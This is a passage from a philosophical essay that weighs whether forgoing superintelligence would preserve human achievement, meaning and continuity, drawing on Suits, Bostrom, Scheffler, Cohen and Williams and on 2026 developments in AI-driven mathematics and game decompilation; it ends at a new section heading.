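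This is a strong reply when the needs are serious. If caring for a patient adds 1 unit of good to a nurse's life, while the illness takes 10 from the patient's, ending the illness is clearly better. Forgoing superintelligence to preserve the nurse's achievement would mean leaving the patient ill. The reply is weaker when needs are milder. A person who wants dinner or a haircut loses little if a friend provides it less well than a robot would, and the friend may gain more from being useful. Lederman suggests that the value of helping one another in small ways might outweigh the robots' greater skill. But people could still cook for their friends in a world with superintelligence, so this value gives them little reason to forgo it.

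### Suits and Danaher on a life of games

In Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), the grasshopper from Aesop's fable defends a life of play against a life of work. Suits defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but doesn't carry it there, because without that restriction there would be no golf. The definition covers much more than what we usually call games. Lederman applies it to the race to the South Pole and prefers the term "artificial projects".

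Suits argues by elimination that only games would be left to do in a perfect world. If machines supplied everything people wanted, nobody would have a reason to work for the results. Scientists would have no unanswered questions to investigate, and nobody would need help. That would leave only activities that people value for their own sake, which Suits argues would be games. Someone who loved carpentry could still build a house by hand, but it would be a game because perfect houses would be available on request.

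Suits also saw how this might go wrong. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people in utopia decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved scientific problems need solving again. Eventually they outlaw the computers, and everybody comes to believe that the work is necessary for survival.

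If a society bans the machines that could do its carpentry, it really does need carpenters, but only because of the ban. Forgoing superintelligence to preserve achievement would create the same kind of need. To the people doing it, the work would be as serious as any work today, though someone who knew its history might see the whole society as playing a game with very high stakes.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the end of work, which he calls "bad for most people most of the time". He considers two ways to live afterwards. In the Cyborg Utopia, people merge with technology so that they can keep up with machines and still make a difference. In the Virtual Utopia, they leave the necessary work to machines and devote themselves to games and worlds they create. He prefers the second, and his objections to work help explain why, since people who had to keep upgrading themselves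 to stay useful would still be under the pressure that makes many jobs unpleasant.

### Bostrom on shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review explains that Bostrom distinguishes two stages. In shallow redundancy, machines do nearly all the paid work, and Bostrom thinks people could flourish if society taught them to enjoy hobbies, art, sport and conversation. In deep redundancy, people no longer need to make an effort even for their own benefit. Tiny robots could keep their bodies fit while they slept, and machines could give them new skills by editing their brains. Bostrom suggests that even loving parents might leave childcare to robots, since a robot would never lose its temper.

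Against deep redundancy, Bostrom offers what The Independent reports as "five rings of defence", each adding something to life that the others leave out:

- pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily because they associate it with drug addiction;
- rich experience, such as understanding deep truths or contemplating great beauty;
- activity that people value for its own sake;
- artificial purpose, which people create by choosing a goal and limiting how they may reach it, as in golf;
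- ties to other people and to traditions, which can create purposes that nobody can hand over to a machine.

The last of these answers the complaint that a life of games has no real purpose. If you care about your friend's wishes and your friend wants you to do something yourself, you can't satisfy that wish by sending a machine. Clearer Thinking's host gave the example of a couple who might be disappointed by an excellent wedding speech if their friend had put no thought into it. Similarly, Bostrom says some traditions would not survive if robots performed the rituals.

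Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some versions of this gimmicky, such as one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The complaint is fair when people invent a need just to give somebody something to do, because meeting that need is much like playing golf. The wedding speech is a more convincing example, because the couple want the speech for its own sake and want this friend to give it. But such purposes depend on people continuing to care who does things for them, and Bostrom acknowledges that many may come to prefer AI companions, which could be more charming and patient than their friends.

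He also thinks people might notice "quiet values" that more urgent problems now hide. These include honouring ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. The idea is attractive, but nobody can yet check how much such values would add to a life.

According to Hammerton, Bostrom also admits that life in his utopia fails one condition in the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, which requires people to produce value in the world. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good should not be enough. Wolf thinks passive appreciation is not enough, but that honouring or protecting a valuable thing can give life meaning, as creating it can. On her view, someone who studied a superintelligence's mathematics closely and taught it to a friend could lead a meaningful life without discovering anything new.

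### Chosen difficulty and needed effort

Two equally skilled bakers get up at four every morning, one to feed a village that has no other bread and the other in a place where perfect bread is free. On Bradford's account, both achieve something, because both exercise their will and competence. But only the first makes something other people would otherwise lack. Choosing difficult work therefore supplies most of what Bradford values, but not the valuable result.

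Bradford considers another objection, that if difficulty is good, we seem to have a reason to wash our clothes by hand. She replies that we usually have better things to do, including harder and more valuable achievements, and points out that people already brew their own beer when they could easily buy better. Her answer also favours chosen difficulty in G, where most of the more pressing tasks would be gone and we would less often have something better to do.

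How much a person would lose therefore depends on what they value in their work. A climber or chess player mainly wants to do something hard and do it well, and might lose little. Chess has remained popular long after machines began beating the champions. Someone who became a nurse to relieve suffering would lose much more.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that even sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly how much she would be able to lift in two years. That would spoil the suspense, but it would not make the lifting easier, so on Bradford's account it would still be an achievement. A greater threat is that people could redesign their bodies, which would make it hard to say whose achievement a record was.

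### One life in each future

Hammerton objects that Bostrom suggests other goods may compensate for lost meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh them against it. An example with invented scores out of 10 shows how much depends on the weighting, by comparing a fairly fortunate person in E with a person in G who accepts all the help available.

| Good | Life in E | Life in G |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 6 | 9 |
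| Health | 6 | 10 |
| Achievement | 7 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 5 | 8 |
| Relationships | 8 | 8 |

If all five goods count equally, the average is 6.4 in E and 7.4 in G, so forgoing superintelligence makes this person's life worse. Now let achievement have weight a, and let the other four goods share the remaining weight equally. Their average is 6.25 in E and 8.75 in G, so the two lives are equally good when

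7a + 6.25 × (1 − a) = 2a + 8.75 × (1 − a)

This gives a = 1/3, so achievement must make up at least a third of what matters in a life, compared with a fifth if all five goods count equally. That isn't an absurd weight for someone who has often sacrificed comfort and health for their work. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Weight achievement must carry |
|---|---|
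| None | 33% |
| Chosen difficulty raises achievement in G to 4.5 | 50% |
| Ordinary automation lowers achievement in E to 4 | 56% |
| AI companions lower relationships in G to 4 | 23% |
| Life in G is twice as long | 79% |
| Life in G is more than 3.5 times as long | No weight is enough |

The last two rows assume that each extra year adds as much good as the others. In Bostrom's 2026 model, the average person's remaining life is 35 times longer in G, so under this assumption even someone who cared only about achievement would get more of it there, a little at a time. The case for forgoing superintelligence on these grounds therefore needs a further assumption, such as that extra years add little, perhaps because of tedium, or that achievement depends on the shape of a whole life and doesn't build up year by year.

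How we combine the scores also matters. Some people think a good life needs balance, so that plenty of one good can't fully make up for a lack of another. We can represent this by multiplying the scores, which gives 10,080 for E and 11,520 for G. The two lives are then much closer, and E is better if achievement in G falls below 1.75, even though achievement has no extra weight. But multiplying also implies that a life with no achievement is worth nothing, however happy and loving it is, which few people would accept about someone they knew.

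All these figures compare single lives. On the total view, the number of lives in G would outweigh a difference of this size, even if each life were somewhat worse than a life in E.

### Declining the help

People in G might be able to avoid the loss by refusing some of the machines' help. Suppose someone accepts the machines' medicine but otherwise lives as in E. They score 6 for pleasure, 10 for health, 7 for achievement, 5 for knowledge and 8 for relationships. When achievement has a weight of one third, this life is worth about 7.2, compared with 6.5 for the original lives in both E and G. If people can decline help this easily, achievement gives them no reason to forgo superintelligence, because they could keep nearly everything they valued about life in E and be healthier.

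Restoring meaningful work by refusing machines' help would probably not be easy. A researcher can refuse help with her own work, but other people will need that work only if they refuse help too. Astral Codex Ten develops Bostrom's passing suggestion of utopia-free zones, where no machine would come to the rescue. One might resemble an Amish farming community, whose members would go hungry if the corn failed. Their work and their mistakes would matter again. Someone who fell into a crevasse might beg for the rescue they had renounced, and children born there would not have chosen the risks. A community could keep modern medicine for the children's sake, but then saving them would no longer be its doctors' achievement.

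Scientific discovery is even harder to restore. Once a superintelligence has answered a question, nobody else can be the first to answer it. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility of erasing the answers from people's memories. They could then feel the excitement of finding out, but they would add nothing to what the world knew.

It might also be hard to keep refusing the machines' help. Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's external skeleton, which gives its soft body shape. Persevering may be harder for someone who can stop at any moment than for someone who has no choice, so a permanent ban on superintelligence could help people who want to have no choice. But it would also take the choice away from everyone else, including patients who would much rather have the cure.

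Declining help therefore has to preserve enough achievement, but not all of it. If achievement has weight a, the life with machine medicine is better than the life in E if its achievement score is above 7 − (1 − a)/a. At a weight of one third, a score of 5 is enough to break even, so chosen difficulty can be a fairly poor substitute for needed effort. At a weight of 80%, the score must be at least 6.75. Someone who cares about little except achievement would therefore have reason to prefer declining help to forgoing superintelligence only if chosen difficulty were almost as good as needed effort.

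## Chess, Go, mathematics and volunteer programming after machines took the lead

Machines already do several difficult things better than any human, which provides some evidence on whether their superiority makes human achievement pointless. Chess players have lived with better machines for almost thirty years, Go players for ten, and mathematicians and hobbyist programmers for only a few months.

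### Chess and Go

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. People kept playing chess, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. That figure includes abandoned accounts, and the boom owed a lot to the internet, the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, so it would be wrong to credit Deep Blue with it. But the boom shows that a difficult activity can spread when everyone knows that machines are better at it.

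Players protect the contest by keeping machines out of it. Tournament rules forbid computer help during a game, and organisers search players for hidden devices. Between games, serious players train with chess programs, and spectators use them to see who is winning. Competing alongside machines worked less well. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of humans and programs, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. But programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

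In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Lee could still have won titles against other people, but he had wanted to be the best player, and being the best human no longer seemed to him to achieve that.

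Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, according to *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023). The study analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. Professionals also began to play new moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good play.

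Some of this improvement may come from imitation, since a professional can memorise a program's usual openings without understanding them. If so, the players' results improved more than their achievements did. Still, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop trying once a machine has beaten them.

### Mathematics in 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It released another 377 results on 6 October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

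In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 solutions in six months among the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most in any earlier year was four. On a longer list of 300 problems, 95 were solved in 2026. According to a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), AI systems or people working with them solved 88 of these, and people alone solved seven.

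Ordinary research changed quickly too. The share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, as Abrishami found in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. By late November it was about half, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

One of the mathematicians involved in the Navier–Stokes work called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison suggests that mathematicians should carry on, as chess players did. But djbinder points out that Go is a contest between people, while mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. Players can always start a new game, but once someone proves the Riemann hypothesis, nobody else can be the first to do so.

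### Answers and understanding

Many mathematicians reply that the goal was always understanding, not solving problems. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Within a week, over 7,000 people had signed. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but describe solving them as only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sign of progress because it almost certainly required a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of rushed solutions will disrupt this process.

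The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain in *After Math* how people can have an answer without understanding it. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, whose ideas people can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. An enormous logical proof used to come with some understanding, because no human could construct one without first having some of the ideas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far a logical proof can now be from an intelligible one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, because his attempts to get a readable version from Claude had run to over 250,000 pages. He admitted that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it.

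Mathematicians said that they cared about understanding before machines took over the proofs, so it is mostly unfair to suspect them of adopting this view for convenience. De Toffoli and Duede trace it to an essay William Thurston published in 1994. Michael Harris called expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

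Not every mathematician mainly wants to see why a theorem is true. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, most loves solving hard problems and solving them first, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He worries that the field is in jeopardy. Someone like him loses much more when machines take the lead than someone who mainly wants to understand.

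Understanding is also safer from machines than discovery is. A machine that understands a proof doesn't make anyone else understand it, just as a machine that plays good chess doesn't make its owner a good player. A person can therefore always achieve understanding for herself, but she may lose the chance to understand something first or to be the one whose explanation others need.

In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for good explanations of why a result is true, much as they now get it for new proofs. This would work as long as people explain things better than machines do. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wants to keep human understanding at the centre of research, but notes that people could also hand AI the work of understanding and applying new ideas.

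### Who gets the credit

These arguments have not made all mathematicians gloomy. Before the October release, Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found the tone of their responses generally positive. After it, Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, wrote that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures, would no more "solve" number theory than the periodic table solved chemistry. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician András Juhász argues for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not for preserving unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. The citizens in Suits's vision protect a familiar way of working when they outlaw their computers to make carpentry necessary again.

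Credit is more contested. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves authorship for humans. According to Quanta's November report, OpenAI nevertheless signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

Disputes over authorship are partly about what counts as an achievement. On Bradford's account, an achievement requires a difficult process carried out competently. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt, which takes little skill to write. Alpöge has a much better claim to an achievement because he used his expertise to guide Claude through repeated attempts, though even he wrote that Claude left him "in awe" near the end. If later models need less guidance, claims like his will weaken.

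### The volunteers who rebuilt video games

Companies usually sell video games without their source code, the readable instructions that programmers wrote. Decompilation means working backwards from the finished program to source code that does the same thing. Fans use it to repair old games, modify them and move them to new machines. It was once so difficult that volunteer teams spent years on a single game. AI can now do much of it easily, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*.

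On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracked the progress of these projects, announced that it would close, saying that AI had "broken the community aspect" of decompilation (VGC, *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing*, 2026). Its operator, Luke Street, blamed low-effort AI contributions and people who copied existing projects to make their own versions (Adam, *KI-Müll zwingt decomp.dev zum Herunterfahren*, 2026). By November, some other decompilation groups had given up altogether (McClure, *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, 2026).

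According to 焦生肉 (2026), *AI利用による悪用を防ぎきれない…ゲームの"合法"リバースエンジニアリングコミュニティが段階的に活動終了*, the statement described AI as very useful when used properly, but said that proper use was extremely hard to define and police. The shared project depended on people who stayed, learned from one another and took care over the result, and AI let strangers contribute without doing any of that. So the volunteers did not give up simply because a machine was better.

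Anyone who only wanted to play the rebuilt games has gained, but people who enjoyed rebuilding them together have lost something that a count of finished games would not show.

### Why the games kept their point

| Activity | What people wanted from it | Can a rule keep machines out? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A contest with other people | Yes, during games | It remained popular |
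| Go | The same, and for some to be the best of all | Yes, during games | Professionals improved, but Lee retired |
| Mathematics | New results, understanding and being first | Only if nobody publishes AI results | AI solved or helped to solve 88 of 300 leading open problems in 2026, and understanding remains |
| Decompilation | Working source code and a shared project | Only if every group can enforce it | The results come faster, and some groups have dissolved |

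A chess result matters only because of who produced it. Nobody needs the winning position itself, so players lose nothing when a machine plays better. But a proof or a piece of source code is useful whoever produces it, so people welcome a faster way to get it, and the slower producers become unnecessary.

Rules against machines also protect competition less well in mathematics than in chess or Go. A player who secretly uses a computer spoils one game, or at worst one tournament, but one published AI proof ends the race to prove that theorem first for every mathematician, including those who refuse to use AI. Mathematicians could hold contests on problems with known answers, as students do at olympiads, but those contests would add nothing to human knowledge.

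Human calculation, an older case, suggests that little may be left of an activity that survives only as a contest. Before electronic computers, many people earned a living by calculating for observatories and engineers. That occupation has vanished, but a few dozen people still compete at the Mental Calculation World Cup. Chess may have done so well partly because millions of people already loved the game.

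These cases bear on the earlier comparison of single lives, in which achievement scored 7 in the Earthbound future E and 2 in the good future G, and had to make up a third of what matters in a life for E to be better. Suppose that a share g of a person's achievements works like chess and survives intact in G, while the rest falls as before. Achievement in G then scores 2 + 5g, and the weight it must carry is

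1/(3 − 2g)

The weight rises to 50% if half of a person's achievements are like chess, and to 71% if four fifths are. This share, g, might be close to 1 for an amateur athlete and close to 0 for a medical researcher, so the popularity of chess should not reassure the researcher much.

### When every activity changes at once

All four activities changed while most others stayed as they were. Lee could leave Go and still live in a world where people needed one another's work, and Tsimerman has taken a temporary job at Google DeepMind. A volunteer who no longer enjoys decompiling games can join a different project. Superintelligence would affect these alternatives too, and none of the four cases shows how people would cope with that.

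The best chess players are admired, and earn a living, partly because millions of people with other jobs watch them. If everyone turned to games, most players would have no audience. That may not matter much, since most amateurs already play without one, but nobody has observed a society whose serious ambitions are all in pursuits like chess.

Some of the present distress, though, would not carry over to G. Juhász admits that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers because they have the most at stake, and asked them about careers and the job market as well as the health of the field. In a future where nobody needed a salary, people might find it easier to enjoy mathematics that a machine had already done. The reactions of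 2026 reflect both a loss of purpose and a fear of losing income, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

Forgoing superintelligence would not have prevented any of these changes, because far less capable AI caused them. Deep Blue could only play chess. To keep theorem-proving or decompilation as they were, humanity would have had to stop developing AI earlier or ban particular uses of the AI it already has. E therefore starts with some of its achievements already gone, which weakens the case for preferring it on these grounds.

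The reactions may also soften with time. Gukesh Dommaraju, who became world chess champion in 2024, was born nine years after Deep Blue's victory and has never known a time when the best player was human. Mathematicians who grow up with AI may likewise not miss being first. But a child in G, unlike Gukesh, would grow up in a world that no longer needed human doctors, teachers and engineers.

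## Scheffler, Cohen and Williams on valuing human life as it is

People might want to keep achievement, but they can also want human life to go on roughly as it is, without singling out any one good. One writer on an online forum asked why we cannot accept the human condition as it existed in 2010.

One person replied that the universe could hold far more sentient life if most of it ran on computers, so anyone who thinks the 2010 world is nearly as valuable must give digital lives little or no weight. Another thought the 2010 world would be fine apart from factory farming and wild animal suffering, but that a technologically transformed one would be much better. A defender of the 2010 world answered that the quality of lives matters, not their number, and that only biological beings are persons. Yet they also took comfort in how many people could still live on Earth. They first turned down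 an offered utopia for fear that serious suffering would appear later, then found it much more attractive on learning that this could never happen. So at least part of their resistance was to the gamble rather than to the good future G.

Samuel Scheffler, G. A. Cohen and Bernard Williams offer better support for the same attitude. Each gives a reason to fear human extinction that does not come from adding up future lives, though none of them was writing about superintelligence.

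### Scheffler on life without successors

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "the afterlife" to mean other people living on after our own deaths. He asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Few of us would be indifferent to this, even though the asteroid wouldn't shorten our own lives. Scheffler expects that many people would also stop caring about much of what they now do. For example, a cancer researcher can happily work towards a cure that is decades away, even if she expects to die before it arrives, but she would have little reason to continue if nobody would be alive to benefit from it.

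The asteroid also kills everyone we love, which could explain the horror by itself. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has been born for over twenty-five years but everyone alive can live out a normal life. James imagines people sinking into apathy, until even sex loses its appeal. Scheffler doesn't insist on her details, but he thinks people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, a claim he calls the afterlife conjecture. If he is right, people are less selfish than they seem, because they would see it as a catastrophe if no more strangers were born, even though they don't treat it as an emergency that everyone now alive will die fairly soon.

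This is a guess about how people would react, and some might find enough other things worth doing. In the sterilisation version of the experiment by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, slightly under half of the participants found extinction uniquely bad, which supports the guess only in part.

Now suppose we learn instead that humanity will survive on Earth for a billion years but never settle another galaxy or build superintelligence. The cancer researcher still has patients to cure, novelists still have readers, and parents can still expect grandchildren. These activities need successors, but not 10⁵² of them, and the Earthbound future E provides enough. The main exceptions are projects that involve reaching the stars.

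G resembles the asteroid more than E does in one respect, since a researcher who expects superintelligence in ten years has little reason to start a thirty-year project. But she has much less to grieve over, because the patients will get their cure.

Scheffler also claims that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. If people weigh the two that way, they should accept much less risk of extinction than Bostrom's 2026 model suggests.

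The argument works less well for the distant future. Hardly anyone is depressed to hear that Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years. Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Humanity will have last generations whenever it ends, so moving the end from a billion years away to a trillion changes who they are without obviously making their loss smaller. This helps explain why expansion adds little. But it also seems to imply that ending in three hundred years would be no worse than ending in a billion. Scheffler can partly avoid this result, because he thinks valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.

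### Cohen on keeping what exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. He describes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. We can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. (A third idea, that people must accept some things as given, is close to Michael Sandel's objection to human enhancement.)

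Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the first way with Michelangelo's *David*. On Cohen's view, Michelangelo should have kept the statue even if he could have destroyed it and used its material, which was too rare to replace, for an even more beautiful *Eve*. A bride who keeps her wedding dress when she could have a finer one values it in the second way. Cohen thought that both kinds of reason apply to humanity, because human beings are valuable creatures and because we are human ourselves. He did not even want to remove all our bad features, such as envy, because they are part of what we are.

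Cohen's bias is against replacing valuable things that already exist. Extinction would destroy such a thing, but leaving distant galaxies empty destroys nothing. A humanity that forgoes superintelligence keeps the valuable things it has and misses out only on those it might have created. Cohen's view also gives no reason to object if people settle empty planets while life on Earth carries on. It counts against superintelligence only if superintelligence would replace human life or change it beyond recognition.

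Cohen accepts that enough extra value can outweigh the bias. To calculate how strong the bias must be for E to match G, suppose that G replaces human life as it is, while E preserves it and so counts for k times its ordinary value. E is then at least as good as G if k is at least 1 divided by E's share of G's value before the bias is applied. The table uses shares from the earlier comparison of theories that don't simply add up welfare.

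| Theory | Share of G's value that E keeps | Smallest k that favours E |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with the lower setting | 98.8% | 1.01 |
| Average, with few background beings | 80% | 1.25 |
| Average, with each past mammal counting as a fiftieth of a person | 40% | 2.5 |
| Total | 8 parts in 10³⁷ | About 10³⁶ |

Cohen's bias toward existing value can therefore settle the choice for people who already think the futures with and without superintelligence are fairly close in value. On the total view, the bias would have to be absurdly strong to outweigh the difference, so it is not enough by itself to rebut the charge that forgoing superintelligence curtails humanity's potential.

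Cohen's examples also have explanations that don't rely on his bias. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that consequentialists can count historical significance as part of a thing's value. *David* might then be worth more than *Eve*. Humanity's history would add to the value of E in the same way, but a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, traces the bias to the pain of losing things we are attached to. On that account, people alive today have a reason to keep human life as it is, but children who grew up in G would be attached to G.

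### Past progress, disease and early death

Cohen has some answers to the objection that a bias towards whatever exists would rule out most of the progress people have made. He held that justice always overrides the bias, so it could not have protected slavery. He also wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity without staying exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues point out that All Souls installed plumbing and electricity without losing its identity, whereas a glass tower in the main quad would spoil it. They call changes that respect existing value "organic", though they admit this is hard to define. Gradual change isn't always organic, since the tower would be just as out of place if it were built over a century.

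Farming destroyed the way of life of many people who had lived by foraging, and a forager with Cohen's bias would have had a reason to resist it. A defender can accept this, because the bias favours whatever exists at the time. But then the case for keeping human life as it is doesn't depend on that life being better than the alternatives, and critics will suspect a mere preference for the status quo, which philosophers try to expose with the reversal test. The bias also gives no one a reason to restore the world of 2010, because that world has already gone.

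Disease and early death make it harder to use Cohen's view against superintelligence. Pugh and colleagues argue that a drug to stop ageing would conserve existing value, much as masons preserve an old building by replacing its worn stone. They also think Cohen's view favours extending the lives of existing people over creating new generations. If such a drug required superintelligence, Cohen's conservatism would give people a reason to build superintelligence, although they would still have to weigh the risk of losing everything else.

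For a conservative who wants to keep individual people, ageing destroys more existing value than almost anything else, but for one who wants to keep a way of life in which each generation makes room for the next, thousand-year lives would be a radical change. Cohen found it "ghastly" to imagine a man steadily replacing his defective flesh with perfect artificial parts. He could probably accept a cure for ageing that left people otherwise as they are, but he would be unlikely to accept a copy of their minds on a computer.

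### Williams on the human point of view

Williams denied that human life needs any importance beyond its importance to human beings. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends the argument of Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice". Most of us treat someone's being human as a reason to protect them. Critics such as Peter Singer call this speciesism, a prejudice like racism, and would rather rely on properties such as sentience or rationality. Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because they matter to us, then being human counts too, because it also matters to us. If they are supposed to be better in themselves, we seem to be imagining that they are "cheered on by the universe". In *The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's notice of his lecture, Williams said that the critics' view involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

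The idea of astronomical waste faces a similar challenge. An empty galaxy counts as wasted only by somebody's standards, and Williams thought there were no standards outside the points of view of beings who care about things. Extinction is terrible from our point of view because we care about human beings. But caring about them doesn't commit us to wanting as many of them as possible, just as loyalty to a family doesn't oblige anyone to keep having children.

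However, longtermists don't need a cosmic point of view either. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* observe that people who deny that humans matter more can also be judging from a human point of view. Likewise, a longtermist can say that she, as a human being, cares about the happiness of everyone who might ever live. Williams regarded extending our sympathies to other animals as a human disposition. His argument shows that her concern has no special authority over other people's, but not that she is mistaken.

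Williams also imagined aliens who are wiser and better than we are and decide that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. He thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). Singer replied that he would be on the side that does what is right, even in the fantastic case where that meant removing our species to prevent much greater misery. Julian Savulescu accepted that people could resist out of self-interest, but thought we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

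### Larry Page's charge against Elon Musk

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk once had a similar argument about machines. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the *New York Times* account of it in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a web page that accompanies their book. Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

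The charge would be serious if digital minds already existed and people mistreated them because of what they were made of. Williams knew that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence. But Musk was objecting to the destruction of humanity, and people don't have to favour their own species to object to being killed. Forgoing superintelligence doesn't discriminate against anyone either, since a mind that is never created can't suffer discrimination. On the total view, the absence of that mind's happiness may still be a great loss, but this would not make the decision prejudiced.

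Loyalty to humanity might even extend to some machines. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon. Since few of us would mind, he concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that we would still think of them as human, because the everyday idea of a human being has little to do with chemistry or genes. If so, digital minds that grew up among us and shared our lives might count as human too.

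Yudkowsky and Soares reject Page's view without appealing to loyalty. They care about minds of every kind, but expect that a superintelligence built in haste would kill everyone and leave the galaxies bleak and empty. They still think humanity should build superintelligence someday, and say that a future locked into the values of present-day humans "sounds outright dystopian". E need not lock in those values, since people changed their minds about morality for thousands of years without superintelligence.

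### Frick on survival, and how much technology it needs

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks why it matters so much that others live on after them. One answer is that more people will get to live good lives. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts this with the answer that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the fitting response is to sustain it. Someone who values tigers in this way wants tigers to exist in the future, but does not need them to exist on every planet.

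If a generation did not mind being the last, Scheffler's argument would give it little reason to have children, but humanity would still have the value Frick describes. Frick leaves open what would count as humanity surviving. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on this question, suggests that few people, when pressed, think humanity is just all living humans. If it is partly a culture, artificial heirs might carry it on. If it is our present biological nature, even E could not preserve it for a billion years, because people would evolve.

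Survival may also require advanced technology, but far less expansion than is at stake in the curtailed-potential charge. Suppose that a settlement has a 1% chance of dying out in any century. With only one settlement, humanity would last about 10,000 years on average. Now suppose there are two settlements with independent risks, and if one dies out, the other can always refound it before the next century. Humanity would then die out only if both failed in the same century, which has a one in 10,000 chance, so it would last about a million years on average. With three settlements, it would last about 100 million years. A handful of worlds is therefore enough for very long survival if their risks are independent, but extra settlements would help much less against a war or a hostile AI that could reach all of them.

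If people can build such settlements without superintelligence, someone who cares only about humanity's survival loses little by forgoing it. But suppose only superintelligence makes the second settlement possible. If the value of survival is proportional to its length, humanity should then accept up to a 99% risk of immediate extinction to build it, because a 1% chance of a million years is worth as much as 10,000 years for certain. Gambles of this kind also make the total view hard to accept. People who value humanity as Frick does can reject the gamble by denying that lasting a hundred times longer is a hundred times better, but they still have to decide how much longer survival is worth.

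## Bioconservative arguments applied to superintelligence

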